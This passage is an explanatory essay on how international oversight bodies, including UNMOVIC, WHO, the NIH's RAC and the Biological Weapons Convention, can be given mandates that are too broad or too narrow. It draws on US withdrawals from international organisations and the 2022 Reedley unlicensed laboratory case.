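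UNMOVIC left a 1,160-page history. The UN Security Council (2007) heard at the commission's closing meeting that editors had removed technical details that could help someone make a weapon, along with the names of people, companies and countries. Future inspectors can read about their predecessors' work, but reading is a poor substitute for practice in questioning a reluctant plant manager. UNMOVIC was the only standing international body whose staff had inspected a country for biological weapons, and no biological inspectorate has replaced it.

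Some of the skill survived in individuals. In 2013 the UN chose Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had worked for both Iraq commissions, to lead its investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. But people retire, and without inspections their successors can't learn the work in the same way. A small permanent roster with regular exercises would have cost far less than the commission did in its idle years.

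### When the leading member leaves

Members can also respond to an expansion by leaving. The United States, usually the largest contributor, has recently left or criticised many organisations, often citing overreach.

| Body | American decision | Main stated reasons | Was overreach among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Order of January 2025, in effect from January 2026 | Handling of COVID-19, failure to reform, political influence of other members, unfair dues | Not in the order |
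| UNESCO | Announced in July 2025, to take effect in December 2026 | Admission of Palestine, "divisive" social causes, focus on the UN's development goals | Partly |
| 66 organisations, 31 of them linked to the UN | Order of January 2026 | Waste, poor management, duplication, threats to American sovereignty | For some of them |
| IMF and World Bank | Stayed, but demanded changes in April 2025 | Too much work on subjects such as climate and gender | Yes, the main complaint |

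The American case against WHO later came closer to a charge of overreach. In July 2025 the administration rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, claiming that they would let WHO order lockdowns, although WHO would still only be able to recommend them. When the withdrawal took effect, the secretaries of state and health said that WHO had abandoned its core mission. That charge could describe an expansion, but they used it mainly to accuse WHO of poor performance and political bias.

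Staying narrow does not protect a body from such exits. The list of 66 included both climate organisations with wide agendas and narrow bodies such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The IAEA, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to bird flu, was not on the list. The US government seems to have judged each organisation mainly by whether it served US interests.

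Leaving a body is also a poor way to reverse a particular expansion. After the United States decided to leave WHO, the remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, which affected outbreak work as well as the programmes that Washington disliked. The United States also gave up its vote on what WHO should do next. It kept its votes at the IMF and the World Bank, where the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of "mission creep" and pressed for a return to their core work. Liu found that some bodies contract when their leading member loses interest in a subject, so a powerful state may get more of what it wants by staying.

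### When nobody owns a known danger

Members who fear overreach may keep a body's mandate so narrow that no body covers a known danger. This gap is harder to notice than overreach, because there is no budget to examine and no body to receive complaints.

The RAC's guidelines had such a gap, because they covered only institutions that took NIH money for gene-splicing research. Companies that took none could ignore the guidelines, though many complied voluntarily. Much American oversight of biological research still depends on who funds it, and not every private laboratory is as careful as those companies were.

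In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed private laboratory, with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious organisms. A congressional committee later reported that local officials had struggled for months to get help from federal agencies. When federal health officials inspected the site in May 2023, they found no evidence of organisms on the government's list of the most dangerous ones. That list is the main basis for their authority over private laboratories, so they had little power to act, and the city and county had to clear the building.

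A body can review one field more than it needs to while leaving out others it should cover. In 2014 the RAC was still selecting some gene therapy trials for an extra review, although researchers had decades of experience with the technique. The National Academies noted that nanotechnology, synthetic biology and brain research raised similar uncertainties but had no comparable public forum. They wrote that gene therapy was not necessarily the field "most deserving of such attention". They suggested that NIH consider a single body for new medical technologies, which would have widened the range of subjects the RAC covered while reducing its workload.

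### Telling the two errors apart

Reviewers can find out which error a body is making by examining recent accidents and near misses in its field and asking who had the authority, staff and money to respond. If several bodies responded and the last one added nothing, at least one mandate is too broad. If officials passed the problem around because it was nobody's job, as they did in Reedley, a mandate is too narrow. If one body clearly had the job and did it badly, changing the mandate may not help. WHO already had authority to respond to Ebola in 2014, but it needed money and better management.

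Routine reviews are harder to judge because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra review does 1 unit of harm through delay and paperwork, and that a serious problem everyone else missed would do 200. The reviews are then worthwhile if they catch such a problem more than once in every 200 cases. If reviewers have found no such problem in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Members would need to see about 600 cases without a catch to be fairly confident that the reviews do more harm than they prevent.

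A body that handles only a few cases a year may never collect that much evidence. Its members then have to rely on judgement, which usually depends on which error would hurt them. Researchers and companies go through every unnecessary review themselves. Officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster tend to prefer too much oversight, because the death of an identifiable volunteer in a trial leads to an inquiry, while the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment rarely appear in statistics.

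Governments differ in similar ways. A state with large laboratories or computing clusters would face most of the inspections, so it has more reason to fear a broad mandate. A state without them could still be harmed by an accident elsewhere, which gives it more reason to fear a gap in what the body covers. Poorer countries often also worry that security work will take money from the training and equipment they joined to get.

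People who agree about these drawbacks can still disagree about which mistake would be easier to undo. Supporters of a broad mandate say that members can remove an unnecessary power later, but that nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Opponents reply that powerful institutions are also hard to remove. The record so far somewhat favours the supporters. NIH took 23 years from its first proposal to abolish the RAC to the end of the committee's reviews, and the Security Council took four years to close an idle inspectorate, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectors. However, none of these cases involved a body strong enough to defy the governments that created it, which is what opponents of a broad mandate fear most.
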